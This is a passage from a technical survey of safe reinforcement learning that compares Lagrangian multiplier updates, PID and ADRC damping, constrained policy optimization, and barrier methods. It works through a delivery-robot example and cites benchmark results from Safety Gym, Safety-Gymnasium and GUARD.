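Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25%, and compared it with fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. RCPO's torque ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly above the limit on three robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, RCPO earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, while the two larger penalties cut torque to about 14% and reward to just below zero. On Walker2d, the agent with no penalty met the limit at 24.6% torque and earned 3,364, so the right multiplier was zero, but RCPO earned only 592.

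PPO-Lagrangian, the most common baseline today, combines the loop with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute PPO-Lagrangian to a 2019 benchmark paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. In the 2025 paper's experiments, λ starts at 1 and η is 0.035. Each round collects 20,000 steps, so a training run of 35 million steps updates λ 1,750 times.

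Implementations differ in how they estimate advantages. RCPO trains one value estimate on r − λc. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) trains separate estimates for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not make the policy update too large.

### A cycle around the right answer

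Suppose the delivery robot finds the best response to λ in every round, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.05. The always-fast policy exceeds the limit of 4 by 6, so λ rises by 0.6. The always-slow policy is 4 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.4.

| Round | λ | Best response | Cost return | Return | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Always fast | 10 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | Always fast | 10 | 20 | 1.25 |
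| 3 | 1.25 | Always slow | 0 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.85 | Always fast | 10 | 20 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.45 | Always slow | 0 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.05 | Always slow | 0 | 10 | 0.65 |

From here, rounds 2 to 6 repeat forever. Over one cycle, the average cost is exactly 4 and the average return is 14, the constrained optimum. But no policy in the cycle meets the limit exactly, so the final policy is either infeasible or too cautious, depending on when the engineer stops training.

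With the update in step 4, the sum of all violations, multiplied by η, cannot exceed the total change in λ. After K rounds, the average cost is therefore above the limit by at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). As long as λ stays bounded, this excess shrinks towards zero as K grows, however much the individual policies vary.

A smaller step size does not end the cycle. With η = 0.01, λ soon stays within 0.06 of its correct value, but the robot still switches between always fast and always slow. It also takes longer to react at the start, choosing always fast for 16 consecutive rounds instead of two.

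One way to use the average is to store every policy from training and pick one at random before each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the chosen policy may by itself badly violate the limit. Engineers therefore usually deploy the last policy, which the guarantee for the average does not cover.

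Gradual policy updates smooth the cycle but don't eliminate it. Suppose the robot adds 0.1(1 − λ) to p in each round instead of jumping to the best response. If it starts at p = 0.3 and λ = 1, then p swings between about 0.3 and 0.5 with a period of about 20 rounds. The cost swings between 3 and 5, so the policy is infeasible about half the time. λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, because it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost falls back to 4.

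### Which variable should move faster

RCPO updates λ slowly so that the policy can nearly finish adapting to each value of λ before it changes. Both step sizes shrink during training, and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's goes to zero. Spoor and colleagues trace this design to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar, which they credit with proving that λ converges to λ*.

Csaba Szepesvári argues in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the policy should be updated more slowly than the multiplier λ. The constrained optimum is the best policy against an opponent who picks the worst λ for it, so λ has to adjust quickly as the policy changes. Danskin's theorem then lets the algorithm treat λ as fixed when it computes the policy's gradient. Szepesvári uses the theorem only as motivation, acknowledging that its conditions don't hold exactly because the worst λ for an infeasible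 policy is infinite.

He simulated both designs on a problem with one state and two actions, much like the robot's. One variable had step sizes of 1/k in round k, and the other had larger steps of 1/√k. In each case, only the variable with the smaller steps converged. When that variable was λ, the policy kept jumping between always taking one action and always taking the other.

The two positions are compatible because the multiplier can converge without determining the policy. In the robot example with a slow multiplier and shrinking steps, λ approaches 1, but every policy is a best response at λ = 1. The usual theory of two-speed algorithms requires the fast variable to settle on a response that changes continuously with the slow one, but the robot's best response jumps from always fast to always slow as λ passes 1.

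A slow multiplier works well when the best response is continuous. For the robot with the speed dial described earlier, the best setting at multiplier λ is 1/(4λ²), capped at 1. With η = 0.1 and a full best response in each round, λ goes from 0.05 to 0.65, 0.84 and 0.79, and the dial settles at the optimal setting of 0.4. The choice of learning speeds therefore matters most when the best policy has to randomise between tied actions.

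When λ is updated much faster than the policy, it acts almost as a switch. Suppose λ jumps to a cap of 2.5 whenever the cost is above 4 and to 0 whenever it is below, while the robot adds 0.01(1 − λ) to p in each round. Then p falls by 0.015 per round when it is too high, rises by 0.01 when it is too low, and ends up within 0.015 of 0.4. Smaller policy steps bring it closer.

This example assumes that the algorithm always correctly determines which side of the limit the policy is on. With noisy cost estimates, a fast multiplier can switch back and forth at random. Stooke and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a multiplier step of 0.1 instead of 0.001. The faster multiplier removed the oscillations in cost, as expected from Szepesvári's argument, but it swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis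 of his proposal, and he found the slow convergence in his simple simulation worrying.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat the problem as one of control engineering. Step 4 adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller, a type known for overshooting. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost. The result is a PID controller, the same kind that regulates many industrial processes:

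λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

Here, I is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update, with K_I in place of η.

The proportional term works like friction on a swing. For very small steps, the robot's learning follows the equation

p″ + 100αK_P p′ + 100αK_I (p − 0.4) = 0

where α is the policy's step size and the primes denote rates of change over training. This is the equation of a swing around p = 0.4, and the middle term is the friction. Without K_P there is none, so the swing never dies down. In the earlier example, α is 0.01 and K_I is 0.1. Adding K_P = 0.5 reduces the distance to the solution by almost 30% per round.

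In other problems, the curvature of the return and the cost can provide some damping even without K_P. The robot has none because its return and cost are both linear in p. Adding K_P also works only if the policy is updated gradually. A robot that jumps to its best response will drive either always fast or always slow at any multiplier other than 1, however the controller set it.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controllers on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary update, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of these environments. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 or 1 reduced the total excess cost during training on all four tasks in their main comparison, for every K_I below 0.1. In one task, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.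 They ran each setting only four times and left a more rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work.

They also made the settings less dependent on the units of reward. Since λ* scales with the rewards, a controller with the same settings takes much longer to reach it when the rewards are larger. They therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives both equal influence. On a simple navigation task, training was then almost identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

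Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control still needs careful tuning for each task. They replace it with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller sets a cost target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit d, rather than enforcing d from the start. It also continuously estimates how much influences other than λ, such as policy changes and noise, are affecting the cost, and adjusts λ to cancel their effect. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of the new rule.

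The guarantee applies to a simplified model in which the cost responds to λ like a simple mechanical system. In that model, ADRC estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control and, with a large enough gain, reacts with less delay. The guarantee does not prove that the policy converges to the constrained optimum.

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on two driving tasks, measured as the share of training during which the cost exceeded the limit. TRPO, DDPG and TD3 are other standard learning algorithms.

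| Algorithm | Task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but the gains for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal were small, and even the best result exceeded the limit for 29% of training. In a separate test of trained policies on a swimming robot, ADRC reduced the violation rate from 28% to 14% with PPO, at almost the same reward as PID. With TRPO, it reduced the rate from 38% to 12% and increased the reward.

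ADRC still needs tuning. With PPO on RacecarGoal, changing one control gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. That is still below PID's 79%, but Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparable search over PID gains in this test.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Damping reduces oscillation in practice, but an operator who deploys the last policy would also want a proof that it is nearly optimal. This kind of proof is called a last-iterate guarantee. It usually gives the number of updates an algorithm needs before its current policy has a return within ε of the best feasible return and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

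Ding and colleagues prove two results of this kind for algorithms that update the policy and λ at the same speed. Both results assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The first algorithm, regularized policy gradient primal-dual (RPG-PD), adds to the Lagrangian a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that discourages large values of λ. A parameter τ sets the strength of both terms.

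The bonus makes the robot's best response continuous. At λ = 1, the robot drives fast exactly half the time, and a small change in λ changes p only slightly. However, the second term biases the solution, moving its cost to d + τλ. With τ = 0.1, the robot settles at p = 0.41 and a cost of 4.10, slightly over the limit. Ding and colleagues show that aiming for a slightly stricter limit can eliminate the violation once ε is small enough.

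A smaller τ reduces the bias but also requires smaller steps. For an error of ε, τ in the theorem is proportional to ε² and the step size is proportional to ε⁴. The number of updates then grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many updates.

The second algorithm, optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD), leaves the Lagrangian unchanged. Before each update, it takes a provisional step in both the policy and λ, computes the gradients at this predicted point, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. When the policy and λ circle the solution, the gradient at the current point leads along the circle, but the gradient at the predicted point leads slightly inward, so each step brings them closer to the solution.

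Under two stronger assumptions, the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per update, and the number of updates needed grows only with the square of log(1/ε). The assumptions are that all optimal policies visit the states in the same proportions and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The second assumption fails for a robot that always starts from the same depot. The constant factor can also be very close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions, the theorem requires a step size of at most 0.000125, and Lu and colleagues point out that the problem-specific constants can be unbounded.

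In a small numerical test by Ding and colleagues, OPG-PD reached the highest return with almost no oscillation, and RPG-PD's return was slightly lower. An older primal-dual method was still oscillating at the end, and its last policy violated the constraint. PID control was stable, but its return was far below OPG-PD's.

Lu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian, a classic method from constrained optimisation. For one cost limit, it maximises

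J_R − (β/2) max(0, J_C − d + λ/β)²

for the current λ, where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the robot no longer gains from going to an extreme. Its best response has a cost of 4 + (1 − λ)/β. At λ = 1, the only best response is therefore p = 0.4, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian has a tie between all policies.

After each best response, λ rises by β/2 times the excess cost. With β = 1 and λ starting at 0, the robot's cost is 5, then 4.5, 4.25 and 4.125, while λ rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each round halves the remaining error. The robot responds fully to λ in every round, as in the cycle above, but now it converges to the right policy. Its cost approaches the limit from above, so an operator who needs strict compliance still has to leave a margin.

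The effective multiplier in this method is λ + β(J_C − d), or zero if that is negative. It has the same form as the multiplier in a PID controller without the derivative term. Stooke and colleagues also note that the quadratic penalty has a damping effect similar to that of their proportional term.

The hard part is finding the best response, because the effective penalty per unit of cost depends on the policy's own cost. The reward therefore changes whenever the policy does, and the usual Bellman methods for a fixed reward do not apply directly. Lu and colleagues solve this subproblem with repeated gradient steps. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² updates of λ and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total, again assuming that runs can start in any state.

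| Method | What stops the cycle | Assumptions | Work for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | Bonus for randomness, penalty on large λ | Some policy strictly below the limit | About 1/ε⁶ updates |
| OPG-PD | Prediction before each step | The same, plus unique optimal state frequencies and every state a possible start | About log²(1/ε) updates, with a constant that may be very large |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Quadratic penalty on excess cost | Every state a possible start | About 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations |

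These results assume a separate set of action probabilities for each state, which is impossible in large problems. Ding and colleagues extend RPG-PD to log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of features, and Lu and colleagues do the same for their own method. Both extensions keep the 1/ε⁶ rate if the approximation errors are small enough. Lu and colleagues say their version avoids a restriction that RPG-PD places on the policy and also handles several constraints.

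Neither extension covers the neural networks that most engineers use. In a grid world with 60 features, the augmented Lagrangian reliably reached the optimal policy, while RPG-PD performed poorly. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no guarantee, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian. Lu and colleagues also describe their method as comparable to PPO-Lagrangian on larger control tasks.

### Fixed and learned multipliers on eight tasks

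Spoor and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of ways to set λ, in a paper they revised in March 2026. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark suite. In the four navigation tasks, a simple robot called Point reaches goals or moves objects while avoiding hazards. In the four velocity tasks, legged robots run as fast as they can without breaking a speed limit.

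For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to trace an empirical frontier of return against cost. They then set two cost limits per task and, for each limit, compared the fixed multiplier read off the frontier with the ordinary gradient update and a PID update. They ran every setting with 10 random seeds, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

The frontiers had different shapes. On PointCircle, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then flattened. On PointButton, the slope was nearly constant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A true frontier never gets steeper as the limit grows, so the Hopper curve shows what PPO learned at each penalty rather than the best return available at each cost.

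The best fixed multiplier also varied widely. At a limit of 25, it was 0.73 for PointPush and 4.33 for PointButton, and tightening the limit to 10 raised the PointButton value to 7.95. Spoor and colleagues used the gradient scaling from Stooke and colleagues in all runs, so the units of reward alone do not explain these differences.

The next table gives the average return over the last 5% of training, with the average cost in brackets. A dagger marks costs above the limit.

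| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.80 (8.5) | 6.62 (9.06) | 22.34 (27.47†) |
| PointButton | 10 | 0.28 (11.4†) | 0.47 (7.8) | 3.83 (15.6†) |
| PointPush | 10 | 0.88 (11.9†) | 0.59 (8.9) | 1.98 (10.7†) |
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5†) | 22.8 (25.5†) | 24.7 (30.8†) |
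| PointButton | 25 | 3.79 (14.1) | 5.59 (26.7†) | 5.41 (24.9) |
| PointPush | 25 | 4.96 (28.1†) | 4.38 (25.4†) | 5.49 (20.4) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6†) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8†) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8†) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (429†) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) |
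| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410†) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418†) |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506†) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

No method was best in all 16 settings. The gradient update met the limit on average in 12 of them, and PID and the fixed multiplier did so in 9 each. Among the methods that met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in 7 settings, PID in 6 and the fixed multiplier in 2. No method met the limit of 25 on PointGoal.

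Many of these wins are too small to be good evidence that one method is better. On Hopper with a cost limit of 400, for example, PID beat the gradient update by about 30 units of return, while the standard deviation between seeds was about 150. Even when the average cost is below the limit, individual runs may exceed it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that more runs satisfy the required one.

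The fixed multipliers often produced costs far from the intended ones. On PointCircle, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to how they smoothed the frontier from which they read the multiplier, but it also shows how much a small error in λ can change the cost.

The results of the two learned multipliers differ most on PointGoal with a limit of 10. PID's return was more than three times that of the gradient update, but its cost was almost three times the limit. Both its return and its cost were close to what all three methods achieved at a limit of 25, so PID had failed to enforce the stricter limit rather than found a better trade-off.

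The likely reason is the choice of gains. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to 0, which they describe as the most common configuration in practice. Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1 in their main experiments. With a K_P of 0.0001, the proportional term adds only 0.0017 to λ for an excess cost of 17, so there is almost no damping. The integral term is also slow, since an excess of 17 in all 1,750 rounds would raise λ from its starting value of 1 to about 4, while the best fixed multiplier for this limit was 4.67. The comparison is therefore a poor test of PID control as Stooke and colleagues proposed it, and Spoor and colleagues list the single PID setting as a limitation.

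The velocity results also show a problem that the multiplier does not explain. Loosening the limit cannot lower the best possible return. Yet on Ant, a four-legged robot, return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 with the gradient update and from 3,332 to 2,204 with PID when the limit was relaxed. On Hopper, the gradient update earned 1,683 under both limits, although its cost rose from 25 to 358. The agents took more risk without earning more, which means that the learning algorithm, rather than the constraint, kept the return down at the looser limit.

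All these results are for PPO. In a preliminary test on PointCircle, with only five seeds, soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, had a frontier with a different shape that was less favourable than PPO's. Since the ranking of methods changes with the limit, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at several limits, including at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. For PointCircle, they suggest limits of 20 and 150.

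## Policy updates that enforce the limit directly

Primal-dual methods have to break the limit to learn how heavily to penalize cost, because λ rises only when the cost is above d. If the delivery robot starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, its excess costs must add up to at least 10 before λ reaches 1, for example through ten rounds at a cost of 5. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they can endanger pedestrians when the robot trains on a real street.

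Starting with a high multiplier avoids the early violations but reduces reward. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried a starting value of 1,000 on simulated point robots, which then met the limit but earned much less reward. The protection also fades, because λ falls whenever the cost is below the limit. If the robot later discovers a riskier and more rewarding behaviour, the λ needed to enforce the limit jumps, and the actual λ takes time to catch up. Achiam and colleagues saw this lag in a simulated four-legged robot trained with a multiplier. The robot roughly met its limit for about 350 rounds, then learned to run, and its cost spiked.

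An alternative is to restrict each update so that the next policy is feasible, or nearly so.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Ideally, each update would pick the policy with the highest return among those that are feasible and close to the current policy π_k. But the algorithm only has data from π_k, so it cannot measure the cost of policies it has not yet run. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) predicts this cost from the cost advantages A_c of π_k. For any new policy π,

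J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_c(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

where the expectation is over the states that π visits and the actions it takes there. This formula is exact, but the algorithm does not know which states π will visit. CPO uses the states that π_k visited instead. The resulting estimate is the surrogate cost, and CPO builds a surrogate for the return in the same way.

The substitution causes an error when a change in behaviour alters how often the agent reaches each state. Suppose a hazard with a cost of 1 lies behind two gates, and a robot enters each gate it reaches with probability 0.2. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both probabilities rise to 0.4, the true cost is 0.16, but the surrogate cost is only 0.12 because it still uses the old 20% chance of reaching the second gate. If the probabilities rise only to 0.3, the change is half as large and the error falls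 from 0.04 to 0.01.

CPO therefore keeps each change small. It limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new action probabilities. Each update solves

maximise E[A_r(s,a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_c(s,a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

with states drawn from π_k and actions from the new policy. The policies that satisfy the KL limit form the trust region.

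For a neural network with thousands of parameters, even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly. CPO approximates the return and cost by linear functions of the parameter change x, and the KL divergence by a quadratic one:

maximise g·x

subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of the return and the cost, c is J_C(π_k) − d, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution moves the parameters in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb). CPO still uses a multiplier λ, but calculates it from scratch at every update, so it does not depend on past violations. With one cost constraint, λ has an explicit formula. CPO then shortens the step if necessary, until the sampled estimates satisfy both the cost and KL constraints.

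For the delivery robot, the surrogate cost is exact because there is only one state. The table shows the robot's policy updates from p = 0.2 with δ = 0.01, computed with the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence.

| Update | p | Cost return | Return | What stops the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 2.00 | 12.00 | |
| 1 | 0.257 | 2.57 | 12.57 | Trust region |
| 2 | 0.318 | 3.18 | 13.18 | Trust region |
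| 3 | 0.384 | 3.84 | 13.84 | Trust region |
| 4 | 0.400 | 4.00 | 14.00 | Cost limit |

After the fourth update, the robot stays at the constrained optimum instead of cycling as it did with a learned multiplier. This is because the update uses the limit to choose p = 0.4 from the policies that tie at λ = 1.

If the current policy is too far above the limit, no policy in the trust region is feasible. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

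x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

A robot that starts at p = 0.6 has a cost of 6. Two recovery steps lower p to 0.53 and then 0.46, and an ordinary update then lowers it to 0.4. Every policy before that last update violates the limit. A larger trust region would speed up the recovery but make the surrogates less accurate.

### A bound too loose to use

Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the cost after an update that solves the surrogate problem:

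J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions in each state. The second term allows for the new policy visiting different states from the old one.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the allowance is about 140, so a limit of 25 gives a bound of 165. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a cost return above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the allowance to 2.5 with the same ε would require making δ about 3,000 times smaller. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995 and limits between 0.1 and 10. At that discount factor, with δ = 0.01, the allowance is 5.6 even if ε is only 0.001.

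Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps every policy feasible if the first one is. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost that grows with the distance from the old policy. For discount factors close to 1, this margin grows so steeply that the policy can barely move, so CPO replaces it with the trust region. The bound on the cost also does not account for sampling error or the error from the linear approximation, so the case for CPO rests mainly on experiments.

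In the first experiments with CPO, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit on every task, and almost exactly to it for the simplest robot. A multiplier method with equivalent trust-region updates often overshot or undershot the limit.

On most tasks, however, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which made CPO's constraint stricter than the original. Without this addition, CPO slightly exceeded the original limit. For the more complex robots, they also had to give later steps much less weight when estimating cost advantages. Otherwise they overestimated the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps.

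### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single limit with a cost allowance L(s) for every state. L is a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. The allowance at the starting state must be at most d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

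expected cost now + γ × expected allowance at the next state ≤ L(s).

Applying this inequality repeatedly along a run shows that the total expected cost is at most the value of L at the start, and therefore at most d. Each condition involves only the action probabilities in one state, so the algorithm can improve the policy one state at a time, which the overall limit had made impossible. With an allowance of 4, the delivery robot's condition is p + 0.9 × 4 ≤ 4, so p can be at most 0.4.

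The method needs a baseline policy that is already feasible to construct L. It starts from the baseline's expected cost in each state and distributes the unused part of the limit as extra allowance. How it distributes this allowance affects the return. In the two-district example, an allowance of 4 in each district yields only 8 of the possible 12 units of extra reward. The best plan requires allowances of 8 in A and 0 in B, but the designer would have to know that plan to choose these allowances.

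Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted set includes an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to one. With a more distant baseline, the method still returns a feasible policy, but the permitted set may exclude the best policy. A very cautious baseline is easier to trust but may limit the return.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, use a log barrier instead. For one cost limit, the algorithm maximises

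J_R(π) + κ log(d − J_C(π))

where κ > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. In the gradient, each unit of cost has a price of κ/(d − J_C), which rises before a violation occurs. With κ = 0.1 and a limit of 4, the price is 0.025 at a cost of 0, 0.2 at a cost of 3.5 and 1 at a cost of 3.9. The robot therefore settles at a cost of 3.9 and a return of 13.9, a loss of 0.1. A smaller κ reduces this loss but brings the policy closer to the limit, where mistakes are more dangerous.

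The first policy's cost must be strictly below the limit, because the logarithm is undefined at or above it. Unlike CPO, the method cannot recover from an infeasible start. It also needs small steps and accurate cost estimates near the limit, since too long a step would push the cost past the limit.

Accurate estimates can require a lot of data. Suppose the robot is 0.1 below its limit and wants to estimate its cost to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Ni and Kamgarpour's general error bound requires about 295,000 runs at a discount factor of 0.9, and 100 times as many at 0.99. The robot's costs vary much less than the bound allows for, and about 1,900 runs would be enough at 0.9. But unless this is known in advance, the number of runs has to be set for the worst case.

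Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy during training with their log-barrier method is feasible. The final policy is close to optimal after on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, apart from an error that depends on which policies the chosen parametrisation can represent. The proof requires technical conditions on the parametrisation. A comparable method that only keeps the average violation at zero needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Halving the error takes 64 times as much data with the log barrier and 16 times as much with the other method. RPG-PD, the regularized method from the previous section, needs a simulator that can start from any state, while these two methods do not. In Ni and Kamgarpour's comparison, RPG-PD needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁴ samples to guarantee that its last policy is feasible.

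### Results on shared benchmarks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided the first large comparison of CPO with Lagrangian methods. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 environments with separate reward and cost signals, plus nine simpler ones for debugging. Each environment's layout changes randomly every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The benchmark measures the final policy's reward, whether that policy meets the limit, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The cost rate therefore includes harm from policies that training later discards.

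Ray and colleagues tested TRPO and PPO without constraints, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. To their surprise, CPO performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. Achiam, a coauthor, was also the first author of the CPO paper, so the result did not come from a rival group. It reversed the CPO paper's 2017 finding, although the tasks were different and the comparison no longer included CPO's added cost for approaching danger as standard.

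Errors in the cost estimates are one possible explanation. CPO relies heavily on these estimates because it aims each update at the limit itself. In the experiments by Lim and Yoo described earlier, CPO met the limit when it had representative cost samples and a safety margin.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, found a similar pattern on 72 combinations of robots, tasks and hazards. They built seven constrained algorithms on the same learning method, TRPO, and compared them with TRPO alone. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, followed by CPO and a variant that updates the policy to increase reward and then projects it back towards the limit. Methods that correct individual actions came last overall, though they worked well on some simple robots.

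CPO kept its reward close to that of unconstrained TRPO, but it often failed to learn safe behaviour on robots with many joints. Lagrangian methods earned less reward and struggled to learn the task at all on robot arms. Zhao and colleagues note that the Safety Gym results showed the same difference between the two approaches.

GUARD sets the cost limit to zero, and the CPO and Lagrangian methods rarely met it. This test is unusually hard because no policy can have a cost below zero. A finite multiplier that enforces the limit may therefore not exist, and the log barrier is undefined for every policy. A log-barrier version of TRPO had the worst reward and safety of the three methods that Zhao and colleagues class as Lagrangian, but this is weak evidence about how barriers perform under a positive limit.

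GUARD reports each algorithm's cost divided by TRPO's, so a lower ratio does not show that the robots had fewer accidents. When Zhao and colleagues replaced eight fixed hazards with eight that chase the robot, the ratio fell for most algorithms, but TRPO's own cost rose sharply.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) aims to make policy updates more cautious. It finds a nearby policy that does worse on the combined reward and cost, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the current policy. In a simplified model with bell-shaped action probabilities, this strengthens the response to rare unsafe actions and weakens the response to rare safe ones. For an action three standard deviations from the mean, the paper's formula with a typical setting makes the response about 30% stronger if the action is unsafe and about 24% weaker if it is safe.

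Mani and colleagues added this change to CPO, a PID-controlled multiplier and two other methods. They trained each version for 10 million steps on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10, and also tested running robots that had to avoid falling. Across five seeds, the change improved safety, reward or both. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tuned its extra settings but left the baselines' settings fixed. A lower cost rate also does not guarantee that every policy met the limit during training.

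### How many more samples a strict limit requires

Guaranteeing that the final policy meets the limit takes more data, even if violations during training do not matter. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) calculate how much more in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They assume a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action, and they require a policy whose return is within ε of the best feasible return.

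For S states, A actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the required numbers of samples are, apart from constants and logarithms:

- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if the cost may exceed the limit by ε
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) if it may not exceed the limit at all.

The first number is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so a constraint requires almost no extra data if small violations are acceptable. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

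ζ is the slack of the safest policy, which is d minus the lowest achievable J_C. The slack of the policy with the best return would not be useful, because it is zero whenever the constraint binds. For the delivery robot, ζ is 4.

The strict guarantee multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². The algorithm has to aim below the limit by a margin that covers its estimation error. This margin lowers the return by up to λ* times its size, and λ* can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep the loss of return within ε in the worst case, the margin can be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ. The estimation error must be equally small, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

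| Robot's limit d | Slack ζ of always slow | Extra factor for a strict guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

At a limit of 0, as in GUARD, the slack is zero and the factor is infinite.

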